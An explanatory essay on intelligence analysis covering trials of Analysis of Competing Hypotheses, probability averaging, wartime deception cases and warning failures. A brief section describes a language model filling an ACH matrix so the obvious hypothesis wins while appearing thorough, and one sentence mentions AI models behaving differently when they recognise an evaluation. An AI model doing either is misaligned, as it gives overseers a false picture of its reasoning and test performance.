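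Folker did not measure confirmation bias, which Heuer designed ACH to reduce. There was some evidence of this bias among analysts. In a 1989 experiment, pairs of US Army intelligence analysts judged which of three routes an enemy would use to attack. They then received three rounds of reports, evenly balanced between the two most likely routes. Their confidence in their first choice tended to rise anyway. They usually recognised when reports contradicted their choice, but gave those reports less weight and sometimes dismissed them as deception.

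Researchers at MITRE then tested whether ACH would help. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues first reported the experiment in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), and Lehner, Adelman and colleagues published it as a journal article under the same title in 2008. The 24 participants worked for a large research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. They had to explain a 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa. The possible causes were a crewman ramming the powder bags in too hard, static electricity igniting them, or the gun captain planting a device.

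Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three explanations after each round. Half used ACH, filling in a matrix as they read. The other half rated the evidence only at the end. Investigators never settled what caused the explosion, so the researchers could not score accuracy. Instead they measured the correlation between how much participants favoured an explanation and how strongly they then rated the next batch of evidence as supporting it. A correlation of zero would mean no bias towards the explanation they already favoured.

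Among participants without intelligence experience, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among the experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ACH did not make participants noticeably more willing to abandon the hypothesis they first favoured.

The benefit for novices looks large, but it comes from comparing seven people with five. The two groups also rated the evidence at different times, and people who rate everything at the end may adjust their ratings to fit their conclusion. The researchers found no sign of this, but they checked only the experienced analysts, who had not benefited from ACH.

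Later trials were less encouraging. Karvetski and Mandel report that Whitesmith (2019) found no reduction from ACH in confirmation bias or in the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. According to a reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis, Whitesmith's sample was seven British intelligence staff and 39 staff and students of King's College London. In a 2020 trial, 191 law students chose more questions that might clear a suspect than questions that might incriminate him, whether or not they had learned ACH.

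### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most informative trial involved 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. In separate papers on this trial, Mandel and colleagues reported the analysts' probability judgments, and Dhami and colleagues studied their written working. The researchers randomly assigned half of the analysts to take a half-day ACH course and then use the method. The other half worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

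The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a prisoner belonged to. They knew that the Acanda made up 5 per cent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. They also knew how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe, and which traits the prisoner had. For example, he was under 40, as were 90 per cent of the Conda and 10 per cent of the Acanda. A fictional truth serum ruled out lying. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives a 46 per cent chance that he was Conda, 31 per cent Dengo, 15 per cent Bango and 8 per cent Acanda.

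| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities, which should be 100 | 177 per cent | 154 per cent |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Gave two or more tribes the same rank | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Took note of all 12 traits | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the traits | 0.68 | 0.17 |
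| Final answer matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Some of the totals are below 25 because the researchers could not extract every measure from everyone's written work.

ACH did not make the analysts more accurate and may have done some harm. The ACH group's probabilities were somewhat worse on average than the other group's, but the differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Neither group did well, since someone guessing at random would pick the right tribe a quarter of the time.

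ACH clearly helped the analysts see which traits were useful, but this did not improve their conclusions. In the group that did not use ACH, analysts who judged the traits well were noticeably more accurate than those who judged them badly, while in the ACH group they were hardly any more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suggest that going through the evidence row by row helps people assess each item, but that this benefit is lost when ACH reduces their assessments to a crude count.

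The tribe problem illustrates this. Suppose an analyst marks a trait "very inconsistent" with a tribe if at most 10 per cent of its members would match the prisoner, and "inconsistent" if 25 per cent would. Every tribe then gets two "very inconsistent" marks and three "inconsistent" marks, for a total of seven points. ACH produces a four-way tie, although the prisoner is more than five times as likely to be Conda as Acanda. This would help explain why so many ACH users reported ties.

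The tribes' shares of the population strongly affect the answer to this problem. Without them, Bayes' theorem would put the Acanda narrowly ahead of the Conda, by 36 per cent to 33. As the comparison of prior probabilities showed, ACH users mostly ignored these shares. The problem is therefore a severe test of ACH, because the answer depends on information that the method leaves out. ACH might do better on a problem where all the hypotheses started out about equally likely.

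### Did the analysts follow the method?

Most of the analysts who had just taken the course did not follow the method it taught. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, while 19 added up the evidence for and against. One applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence. Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier report of army intelligence officers who resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

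Ignoring the rule about supporting evidence was arguably an improvement. Britain's Ministry of Defence similarly tells analysts in its handbook to score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and then add up the scores. Analysts who follow those instructions will believe they are using ACH when they are using a different method.

The analysts also showed less confirmation bias than Heuer's account suggests. Among the 20 people without ACH training whose method the researchers could identify, only four counted just the favourable evidence. Researchers later gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets problems designed to reveal how they weighed evidence. About two-thirds balanced both sides, 19 per cent relied only on supporting evidence and 15 per cent only on opposing evidence. Many analysts may therefore not need ACH to correct confirmation bias, although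 the army analysts of 1989 apparently did.

Even the matrix layout Heuer recommended, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, may be a mistake. In an experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university, most of those who saw this layout relied on supporting evidence, while most of those who saw the table with its rows and columns swapped did not. The participants were mainly young students working on short problems, so the result justifies testing other layouts with analysts, but not yet redesigning the forms.

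### Judging unreliable evidence

Real analysts rarely know exactly how common a trait is. They get reports that something is "likely" from sources of doubtful reliability. Karvetski and Mandel tried to reproduce this with 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. In six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check and two informants, with the standard NATO codes for source reliability and information credibility.

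The cases had no right answers, so the experiment tested coherence rather than accuracy. Before seeing any cases, participants put their own numbers on terms such as "highly likely" and "fairly reliable". The researchers could then apply Bayes' theorem to each person's numbers and compare the result with what that person concluded.

ACH did not bring people's judgments closer to Bayes' theorem. In both groups, the probabilities people gave the two hypotheses tended to add up to more than 100 per cent, and people adjusted their estimates too little in response to the evidence. By their own numbers, their answers should have been about 33 points away from fifty-fifty on average, but they were only 13 points away after the researchers corrected the totals to 100 per cent. The CIA's Bayesian trials had tried to correct the same kind of underreaction.

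Karvetski and Mandel also included pairs of cases that were identical except that the two hypotheses had swapped places. A consistent person would give matching answers to both. The answers differed by 22 points on average with ACH and by 18 without it. This difference is small and of borderline statistical significance, but it counts against the common belief that structure makes analysts more consistent.

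ACH users also gave too much weight to worthless evidence. When participants judged an informant to be no more accurate than a coin toss, the informant's claim still affected their matrix scores about a third as much as a claim they considered certain.

Another experiment, by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), suggests that ACH encourages double counting. Participants who used it tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence. When the researchers made the overlap more obvious, participants double counted even more. Their probability estimates were also less coherent after they used ACH than before.

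### What did raise accuracy

Mandel and colleagues greatly improved the 50 British analysts' answers by correcting them afterwards in two steps, without teaching the analysts anything.

They first made each analyst's four probabilities add up to 100 per cent, a procedure called coherentization. If an analyst gave the tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total would be 120, so the correction would take 5 points off each and leave 15, 25, 35 and 25. In general, it finds the coherent set of numbers *c* that is closest to the analyst's original numbers *y*, by minimising:

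(y₁ − c₁)² + (y₂ − c₂)² + (y₃ − c₃)² + (y₄ − c₄)²

The *c* values must add up to 1, and none can be negative. Imposing these constraints reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each number by the total would have reduced it slightly more, to 13.

They then averaged the corrected answers of different analysts. The average of all 50 had an error of 9 points, 61 per cent below the original figure. Most of the gain came from averaging the first two or three analysts' answers. Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts did not help.

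These percentages overstate the analysts' insight. When the researchers put random numbers through the same process, the error fell by a similar amount. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25 per cent would have been about 13 points out, and correcting the totals only brought the analysts to roughly that level. Someone who just copied the tribes' population shares would have been about 10 points out, and the combined judgment of 50 analysts was barely better than that.

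The order of the tribes is better evidence that averaging captured some real knowledge. The average ranked the tribes more accurately as more analysts were included, but adding more random numbers did not have this effect. Averaging takes little effort, but agencies would have to change how they work. They usually ask one analyst to write a draft and others to review it. To use averaging, they would need several people to put numbers on the same question, ideally before seeing each other's answers.

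Brief training in probability may help too. Across eight problems in a 2015 experiment by Mandel, only 53 per cent of analysts chose the hypothesis they had just rated as more likely. After a short lesson with tree diagrams, 83 per cent did. The diagrams replace percentages with counts. For State B, an analyst might imagine 100 autumns, five of them with an invasion. Blood supplies move forward in three of those five, and in about five of the 95 peaceful autumns. So about three in every eight autumns when blood supplies move forward end in an invasion. The formula gave the same answer earlier, but writing out the counts makes the peaceful autumns much harder to forget.

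### Can a technique create the opposite bias?

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued more broadly in 2018 that biases come in opposing pairs. An analyst can be overconfident or underconfident, and can cling to an old view or drop it too quickly. A structured technique that pushes everyone in one direction may therefore improve some analysts' judgment and worsen others'. Its designers would need to know which bias an analyst has, and how strongly, to say whether the technique would help.

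ACH may have this effect when analysts follow its instruction to disregard supporting evidence. Most of the Dutch analysts who weighed evidence both for and against a hypothesis changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only a third of those who relied solely on evidence against a hypothesis did. That second group had just nine people, and nobody had told them to use ACH, so this is only weak evidence about the method.

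Techniques that ask analysts to imagine more possibilities also risk inflating their probability estimates. In two experiments with undergraduates, Mandel asked for the probability of a terrorist attack and, separately, for the probabilities of an attack by al-Qaeda and an attack by anyone else. On average, the two separate probabilities added up to 2.4 times the overall probability. A group that lists six ways a war could start may likewise come to think war more likely without learning anything new.

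Artner, Girven and Bruce's 2016 RAND review, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, cites two experiments by Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen. That is a fair defence of reports that only list scenarios, but not of reports that also state which future is most likely, as some of the CIA papers in RAND's sample did.

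The RAND review also reports mixed results for devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the group's view as an exercise. The technique did not necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and it sometimes made them more confident in what they already believed.

Chang and colleagues also accused intelligence agencies of "noise neglect", meaning that they worry about bias but overlook random inconsistency. Mandel and colleagues give an example of how ACH can add such noise. Three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A, and that three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. All of them count five points against A. But they differ on what deserves a "very inconsistent" mark, so they count six, five and three points against B. As a result, the first analyst ranks A first, the second reports a tie and the third ranks B first.

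### What the reviews concluded

Artner and colleagues read 63 reports from the CIA, the DIA and the National Intelligence Council, mostly from 2013 and July 2014. Only 18 showed any use of structured techniques, usually alternative scenarios. None visibly used ACH, though some analysts may have used it without saying so.

The reviewers judged that the reports that used structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. This is an advantage for warning, where serious mistakes often come from that assumption. But the reviewers did not check whether any of the reports turned out to be right. Analysts also chose when to use the techniques, and may have used them on broad questions that had several possible answers anyway.

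Coulthart was more positive about ACH in a 2017 review of 12 structured techniques, calling it effective and the evidence for it highly credible. He had been more cautious in his earlier research, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, which he called a "modest attempt" to evaluate 12 techniques. Mandel and colleagues reject his verdict on ACH because the studies available at the time were small, often lacked a proper comparison group and seldom measured accuracy. They are right about the evidence, and larger trials since have not supported his conclusion.

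### How the defenders reply

Supporters of structured techniques say that laboratory problems are too neat. The researchers answer that if ACH cannot help when every fact is clear, it is unlikely to help when the facts are unclear. This is plausible but not certain. A matrix should help most when there is a lot of evidence, and a page with 12 traits barely tests that. The Iowa experiment, with its 60 items, came closer to testing it, and ACH did not help the experienced analysts there either.

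Another reply is that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, not to produce exact probabilities. The tribe experiment tested whether ACH improves ranking. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the right one, the ACH group averaged 0.29 and the other group 0.24. Chance could easily explain the difference, and both groups ranked the tribes badly.

Defenders can also point out that the British analysts were beginners with half a day's training, and nobody seems to have run a large trial with people who have used ACH for years. But the Iowa analysts had a median of nine and a half years' experience in intelligence, though not necessarily with ACH. Karvetski and Mandel suspect that the technique may harm the best analysts' judgment most, because it takes their attention away from the problem itself. An agency could test this hypothesis by comparing how ACH affects its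 strongest and weakest analysts.

Heuer also recommended ACH for groups, but most of the experiments tested people working alone. One small study used nine groups of three students. Confirmation bias persisted, and it was stronger when a group's members started with similar beliefs. This supports Heuer's advice to bring together people with different backgrounds. However, every group used ACH, so the study could not show whether the matrix itself helped.

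The claim about transparency is partly testable. Of the 25 British analysts who used ACH, 9 reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix. A supervisor who relied on those matrices would have misunderstood how the analysts reached their answers. A matrix may still help colleagues find where they disagree, but none of these experiments measured that. A simple test would be to give reviewers a flawed assessment, with or without its matrix, and measure how quickly they find the flaw.

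The experiments also provide little evidence on whether ACH gets people to consider more hypotheses. In the tribe, graffiti and Iowa problems, the researchers supplied the hypotheses. One study of 27 junior engineers did count the hypotheses people came up with. Those using ACH did not consistently come up with more than those using two other techniques, but neither of those techniques was mainly a way of testing hypotheses.

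Two arguments for structured techniques are weak. Heuer and Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it targets a proven flaw in human thinking and appears to work, but a method can appear to work for years if nobody checks its results. Artner and colleagues add that agencies would probably not have spent so much on the techniques if their experience had been bad. However, Congress had told the agencies to use them. The techniques also take time, which was the complaint Artner and colleagues heard most often from analysts.

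Research so far favours using the matrix to examine individual items of evidence rather than using its totals to pick the most likely hypothesis. An agency that wants better probabilities has more reason to average separate estimates from three analysts.

### ACH with language models

It is not yet clear whether ACH improves the conclusions of AI language models. According to mattdot, an undated project page about using structured techniques with such models, no study has compared a model's answers with and without ACH. The magnet analysis by GroundWork's AI tool was a single case about the next five years, so it cannot show whether the matrix made the tool more accurate.

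According to the project page, the method could fail if a model lists several hypotheses as instructed but then scores the evidence so that the most obvious one wins. The finished matrix would look thorough even though the model had not tested the alternatives.

Researchers could test ACH more easily with AI models than with human analysts. They could have a model solve hundreds of problems with known answers, both with and without ACH, and repeat each one to see how much the answers vary. They should include problems where the obvious explanation is wrong, which ACH is supposed to help with. Even if ACH improved the model's answers, that would not show that it helps human analysts, because a model can consider far more evidence at once than a person.

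## How do concealment and deception defeat an indicator list?

The likelihood ratios for State B's border were based on the assumption that State A was not hiding much. An attacker that knows it is being watched can change those ratios by hiding a sign or by showing it so often in peacetime that it no longer indicates an attack.

State B's analysts estimated a 0.6 chance of seeing blood supplies move forward before an invasion and a 0.05 chance of seeing this otherwise. If State A starts moving the blood at night in bakery vans, the 0.6 might fall to 0.1. Seeing no blood then multiplies the odds of an invasion by 0.9 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, so an estimate of 5 per cent barely changes. Analysts who don't know about the vans will keep using the old ratio of 0.42 and lower their estimate to about 2 per cent. Concealment also makes a sighting weaker evidence, so a report of blood should now only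 double the odds of an invasion, where before it multiplied them by 12.

State A can weaken this indicator without hiding its troops. It can hold large exercises several times a year, until the chance of a big troop movement without an invasion rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The likelihood ratio for troop movements then falls from 3 to about 1.1. Genuine photographs of tanks that would once have raised the estimated chance of invasion from 5 to 14 per cent now raise it to less than 6.

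Moving blood in bakery vans is denial, while holding the exercises is deception if State A does so to give its build-up an innocent explanation. Grabo tells analysts not to confuse ordinary military secrecy with deception, because armies keep secrets whether or not they are about to attack. Secrecy may leave a victim unprepared, but it doesn't normally lead him to send his forces to the wrong place, as deception can. She also thinks governments save elaborate deception for major occasions, because people soon stop believing a government that lies constantly.

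### Confusing the target or convincing it

Some deception only makes the target less sure. State A might spread a dozen conflicting stories about when it will attack, where, and whether its generals agree. These stories can obscure the reliable reports and exhaust the people sorting them. False reports can have the same effect even when the adversary didn't plant them. In the autumn of 1950, a mass of false reports obscured China's intervention in Korea, and Grabo thinks many of them came from people in the Far East who fabricated intelligence, not from the Chinese government. According to writers she cites, a victim who hopes to avoid war almost always responds to ambiguity by putting off decisions.

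A more ambitious deceiver wants the target to be confident of a false answer. Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, a study of deception and surprise in war, describes the goal as an enemy who is "quite certain, very decisive and wrong". Suppose State B's spies obtain a secret order sending State A's troops home next week. The analysts think the chance of obtaining such an order was 0.2 if State A is holding an exercise and 0.01 if it is preparing an invasion, so they divide the odds of an invasion by 20. But if State A would plant the order before an invasion, and this raises the chance of obtaining it in that case to 0.2 as well, the order should not change the odds.

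A genuine document can also mislead. On 5 November 1941 the Japanese navy issued a war plan that accurately described its coming attacks on the Philippines and South-East Asia. The navy gave the orders for Pearl Harbor only by word of mouth, so an American agent who stole the plan would have found no hint of the attack on Hawaii.

Confusion leaves an estimate roughly unchanged, and a cautious government can still prepare. False certainty is more dangerous because it gives the government a reason to stand its forces down. Grabo doubts that deceivers create complete false certainty very often.

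### Germany and Stalin, 1941

In December 1940, Hitler ordered preparations for an invasion of the Soviet Union. Germany could not hide an army of about three million men, so it offered false explanations for it. In February 1941, the German high command told its staff to present the build-up in the east as a huge feint, meant to distract the British from a coming invasion of Britain. German aircraft were still bombing British cities, which made this more believable.

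The story that suited Stalin better was that Hitler was massing troops to extract grain, oil or territory, and would issue an ultimatum first. Whaley identifies this as a common ruse, in which an attacker who has decided on war lets the victim think he is bluffing. The victim then believes he has more time and more choices than he does. Whaley says Japan did the same before Pearl Harbor, and Israel before it attacked Egypt in 1967.

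Stalin received many accurate warnings. Churchill sent one in April, and Soviet agents in Tokyo and Berlin sent others. In March the head of Soviet military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, reported several versions of the German plan, including one close to the actual plan. He concluded that documents predicting war that spring were probably disinformation from British or even German intelligence. When a source in the German air ministry reported in mid-June that preparations were complete, Stalin wrote on the report that the source was a "disinformer". He believed that Britain wanted to drag him into the war, and that Hitler would not open a second front before dealing with Britain.

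Stalin had in effect been waiting for an ultimatum as an indicator of war, but Germany did not need to issue one and attacked on 22 June without it. Orders that reached some Soviet units a few hours before the attack warned that it might come but also told them not to respond to provocations.

### Egypt and Israel, 1973

Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the Concept". It rested on good evidence, including documents from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser. It was roughly true until October 1972, when President Sadat told his generals to plan a limited war with the weapons they had. Their troops would cross the Suez Canal and stay close to it, under the protection of anti-aircraft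 missiles. Egypt no longer needed the long-range weapons, but Israeli analysts still treated them as a precondition for war.

Meanwhile, Egypt made its preparations look routine. It called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times in 1973. In the spring Israel mobilised some of its forces in response to one set of preparations, at considerable expense, and no attack came. Historians disagree about whether Sadat had intended one. Either way, Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had said that war was unlikely and appeared to have been right.

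On 1 October Egypt began another large exercise. It released some reservists on 4 October and let it be known that officers could apply to make a pilgrimage to Mecca. On the day of the attack, soldiers sat by the canal without helmets, fishing and eating oranges. Few of them had to pretend to be relaxed, because most of the Egyptian army had learned of the war only hours beforehand, if at all. Israeli analysts explained Syria's build-up separately, thinking that Syria was afraid of Israel after losing a dozen aircraft in an air battle in September.

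Some of the evidence fitted an attack better than an exercise. On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which an annual exercise would hardly require. Israeli military intelligence still rated war as unlikely on 5 October. That night Marwan warned the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service that the attack would come the next day, and Israel started a full mobilisation in the morning. Egypt and Syria attacked at two in the afternoon.

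Repeated exercises explain why Israel learned little from observing the troops, but not why its analysts discounted the evacuation. They did so because they held a belief that outweighed this evidence. Half a century later, Hamas encouraged a similar belief in Israel that Hamas did not want a war.

### India's nuclear tests, 1998

In late 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in India's north-western desert. Declassified documents published by Burr (2013) call the photographs "as clear as mud", but the US ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed Indian officials some of the imagery while pressing India to stop, and India suspended the work. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, argues that this taught India which signs American analysts looked for. Observers who reveal the signs they look for risk making those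 signs easier to hide. This also applies to researchers studying AI models that behave differently when they recognise an evaluation.

In March 1998 a coalition led by the Hindu nationalist BJP took office in India. Its manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) reports that a CIA paper of 13 April nonetheless suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent. India had come close to testing several times and pulled back, and Richelson thinks this may have helped convince analysts that it would pull back again. When American officials raised the subject that spring, Indian leaders replied that they were reviewing their whole security policy and were unlikely to do anything hasty.

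By then they were already preparing the tests. Clark describes crews who worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking places by dawn. They hid the shafts under camouflage netting and the cables under sand and plants. Radio operators used code words, and one shaft was called "White House". Scientists travelled in small groups under false names, supposedly to attend conferences. At the site they wore army fatigues to look like maintenance troops from above. Even senior ministers did not know. India exploded three devices on 11 May and tested again two days later.

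Clark adds that India staged preparations for a ballistic missile test at a range more than a thousand miles away, to draw the satellites off. This is the best-known part of the story and perhaps the least certain. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who reviewed the failure for the CIA's director, said he would not give that report much credence, but he did say that India had run an effective denial effort.

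When asked how much of the surprise was American failure and how much was Indian success, Jeremiah answered "about equal". He found that analysts and policymakers had expected the BJP to behave like Western politicians, who often drop campaign promises once in office. They also could not see why India would test and lose economic benefits. Only one analyst was regularly assigned to watch for a test. Jeremiah's ten analysts later spent five days on the evidence and could piece together some signs, but they already knew what had happened, and similar activity had gone on at the site for years.

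Best (1998) records in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* that Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts, encouraging contrary hypotheses and coordinating the different kinds of intelligence collection. Best doubts that these steps would fully stop analysts from dismissing foreign decisions that seem irrational to them. Analysts may also have missed a last chance to give warning. The Independent reported that clear evidence of the preparations reached Washington around midnight, hours before the explosions, while the responsible analysts were not on alert. Jeremiah did not think that better warning would have stopped the tests.

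Wisner's decision to show the pictures was not obviously a mistake either. Jeremiah believed it had probably prevented a test in 1995 or 1996, and intelligence has little value if nobody is allowed to use it. But analysts should have lowered their confidence in satellite imagery afterwards.

### Why deceivers agree with their targets

Stalin expected an ultimatum, Israel expected Egypt to wait for bombers, and American analysts expected India to avoid sanctions. In each case, the deceivers only had to protect a belief their target already held.

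It is much easier for State A to keep State B's estimate of an invasion low than to bring a high estimate down. If State B puts the chance at 5 per cent, State A only needs to keep the evidence from raising that figure, so likelihood ratios near 1 are enough. If State B already puts the chance at 80 per cent, lowering it to 5 per cent requires evidence that divides the odds by 76, and few forged orders would be that convincing.

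A target who believes the false story will also explain away contradictory evidence without help. Whaley concludes that the best deception makes the real plan look implausible and the false one plausible in light of the victim's experience. In 1944 the Allies could not hide that they were going to invade France, but German commanders already expected the main landing near Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The Allies invented an army in south-east England to reinforce that expectation.

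This makes it hard to tell how much any deception achieved. Stalin might have rejected the warnings in 1941 even if Germany had told no lies.

### What Whaley's cases can show

Whaley tried to answer such questions by counting. Grabo reports his figures for the cases in which an attacker achieved surprise:

| What surprised the victim | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Place of the attack | 72% |
| Time | 66% |
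| Strength | 57% |
| Style, such as a new weapon | 25% |

The shares add up to 220 per cent, so victims were wrong about two of these four things on average. A government can therefore correctly predict an attack and still lose the first battle. Whaley also found that deceivers nearly always succeeded, even against victims who were also skilled deceivers, and that a few old tricks kept working. Hardly any victims discovered the deception plan beforehand, because very few people knew it. In 1956 even the British commander-in-chief for the attack on Suez did not know that Britain and France were colluding with Israel.

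The evidence doesn't justify Whaley's description of the deceiver's near-certain success as an "irrefutable" conclusion. The percentages describe only surprises that worked. Estimating how often deception succeeds also requires counting failed attempts, which are less likely to appear in memoirs and war histories. The percentages also depend on judgments, often made decades later, about what each victim had expected.

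The figures are also hard to apply to strategic warning because, as Grabo notes, the book deals largely with military deception about the place, time and strength of an attack. Several of the usual tricks, such as bombing the wrong stretch of coast, are impossible before a war has started, and others would only alarm a victim who suspected nothing. The counts give good reason to expect surprise about the details of an attack, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a government can hide that it intends to attack at all.

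### Countermeasures

Analysts can give more weight to evidence that an attacker could not fake without weakening its own attack. A denial does not weaken an attack, and Russia issued denials before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Releasing a few thousand reservists weakened Egypt's force very little, because it kept the rest. But Egypt could not have crossed the canal if it had taken its bridging equipment back to Cairo. Grabo's advice is to "keep your eyes on the hardware" and to remain worried while the capability to attack is steady or growing, whatever the adversary's diplomats are offering. Even preparations that take a lot of money and effort, though, do little to rule out a bluff.

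Sources that the adversary doesn't know about are also valuable, since India could dodge the satellites only because it knew roughly what they saw. State B might learn more from orders placed with a firm that makes refrigerated boxes than from another satellite pass over the field hospitals. But such a source is lost once somebody uses it carelessly, and it can still pass on a falsehood its own government has told it. Grabo recommends setting aside everything of doubtful origin, building a short list of facts from sources with no reason to deceive, and checking the doubtful material against that list. She says this sounds obvious but that people usually don't do it.

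Checklists take less effort. Heuer and Pherson's handbook has analysts ask whether the adversary has the motive, opportunity and means to deceive, and whether it has done so before. They also ask how easily it could manipulate each source and whether the evidence is consistent with other information. Nearly any serious adversary has a motive and some means, so asking about these will seldom change anyone's mind. The question about manipulating sources is more useful. In 1998 it would have led analysts to the imagery that Wisner had shown. There is little evidence, however, on whether such checklists catch deception.

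CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) recommends a "premortem", in which analysts assume that their current view is wrong and look for hypotheses that would explain the odd facts better. This at least challenges the belief that a deceiver would exploit. In September 1973, for example, Israeli analysts could have asked how Egypt might fight without bombers.

A government can also prepare for an attack it doesn't expect. Grabo points out that routine dispersal of the American fleet would have saved it at Pearl Harbor even if every estimate of Japan's intentions had stayed wrong.

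### When deception explains everything

Grabo wants analysts to assume that deception is likely whenever an adversary is mobilising and the stakes are high. Clark goes further and says that when a government promises not to do something, analysts should start looking for evidence that it will. Yet Stalin was so suspicious of British deception that he dismissed true warnings. Suspicion also weakened Bagley's case against the defector Nosenko, because a clever enough KGB plot could explain almost anything Nosenko said.

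An analyst on State B's border could easily take blood at the field hospitals as a sign that State A is preparing to invade, and the absence of blood as a sign that State A is hiding it. But the two observations can't both raise the estimated probability of an invasion. If the chance of seeing no blood in peacetime is 0.95, then seeing none multiplies the odds of an invasion by at most 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, and only if State A's concealment is perfect. Analysts who grow steadily more alarmed as quiet weeks pass have made a mistake. Suspecting that State A could fake a reassuring sign is a reason to ignore the sign, which returns the estimate to where it was before.

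Actual evidence of deception, however, can raise the estimated probability of an invasion. Suppose State B catches State A planting a false order, and its analysts put the chance of catching such a plant at 0.3 before an invasion and 0.05 otherwise. The discovery multiplies the odds of invasion by six, which raises an estimate of 5 per cent to 24 per cent. The analysts have to include the 0.05 because armies also practise deception in exercises. They can use this ratio only if they have evidence that the order is false, such as an intercepted instruction to let it leak, and not merely because the order seems too convenient.

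## Why are leaders surprised after they have been warned?

Even when analysts see through a deception, their leaders may not act on the warning. Suppose State B's analysts spot the planted order, conclude that State A will probably invade, and tell their minister. The minister may have heard the same warning last autumn, or may fear that calling up reservists would start the war. Grabo recalls a meeting at which someone said that indications analysts had correctly forecast North Korea's attack in June 1950 and China's entry into the war that autumn. A newcomer answered that "you couldn't have done a very good job, because no one believed you".

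Six things have to happen between the evidence and a useful response:

1. Someone collects the evidence.
2. Analysts understand what it means.
3. They state their conclusion clearly.
4. The conclusion reaches a person with the power to act.
5. That person believes it.
6. The person acts while there is still time.

A warning fails if any one link breaks. If each of the six links held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the chain would hold only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). Making one link perfect would raise this to 59 per cent, which may be why reforms after a failure so often disappoint. In several famous cases, the trouble started before the failures of belief or action that people usually mean when they say leaders "ignored the warning".

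### China enters the Korean War, 1950

By the end of September 1950, the United States and its allies had pushed North Korea's army back to the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas. Shortly after midnight on 3 October, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. India passed the warning on to Washington, where codebreakers were already reading Panikkar's cables, according to History Is Now Magazine's *The Longest Retreat in US History*.

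China's warning was clear and reached President Truman, but he distrusted Panikkar, the Indian ambassador who relayed it. He thought Panikkar had often sided with the Chinese Communists, and that China was trying to frighten the United Nations before a vote on Korea. American troops crossed the 38th parallel within a week.

A CIA memorandum of 12 October 1950 called full-scale Chinese intervention in Korea a "continuing possibility" but "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union had decided on a world war. Three days later General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, also told Truman that there was very little chance of it.

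Chinese troops attacked in late October and then disappeared into the mountains in early November. Washington had more than two weeks to reconsider. On 24 November a new national estimate still found the evidence inconclusive on whether China was committed to a full-scale offensive. MacArthur began his final offensive that day, and his staff thought he faced at most about 70,000 Chinese soldiers. There were about 300,000, and by the end of December they had driven his forces out of North Korea.

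Former officials and historians still disagree about whom to blame for the surprise at China's intervention in the Korean War. Ovodenko (2007) stresses that national security officials had received many reports and verbal warnings that China might intervene. Rose (2001), in *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*, treats the surprise as an intelligence mistake. Thomas Patton, who had worked on Korea at the time, objected in *A Personal Perspective* (2002) that Rose's article was unbalanced and unjust to the analysts, including those who were wrong. The Strategy Bridge's *Failure to Communicate* puts much of the blame on analysts' desire to please their superiors.

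Given the October memorandum, it is hard to clear the analysts of blame. Truman rejected Zhou's message, but he had no official estimate that China would probably fight. Grabo's claim about the indications specialists can still be true, since she says that the best judgments in a crisis have often come from a minority inside every agency. A dissenting footnote would not show such a minority, because footnotes record disagreements between agencies.

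### Czechoslovakia, 1968

The United States collected plenty of evidence before the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the CIA reported it. On 17 July 1968, the agency's estimators told its director, Richard Helms, that they could not predict what might provoke an invasion, but that the danger would last for some time. On 2 August, its military researchers wrote that the Soviet command had "completed military preparations sufficient for intervening in Czechoslovakia if that is deemed necessary" (CIA, *Lessons Learned from the 1968 Soviet Invasion of Czechoslovakia*).

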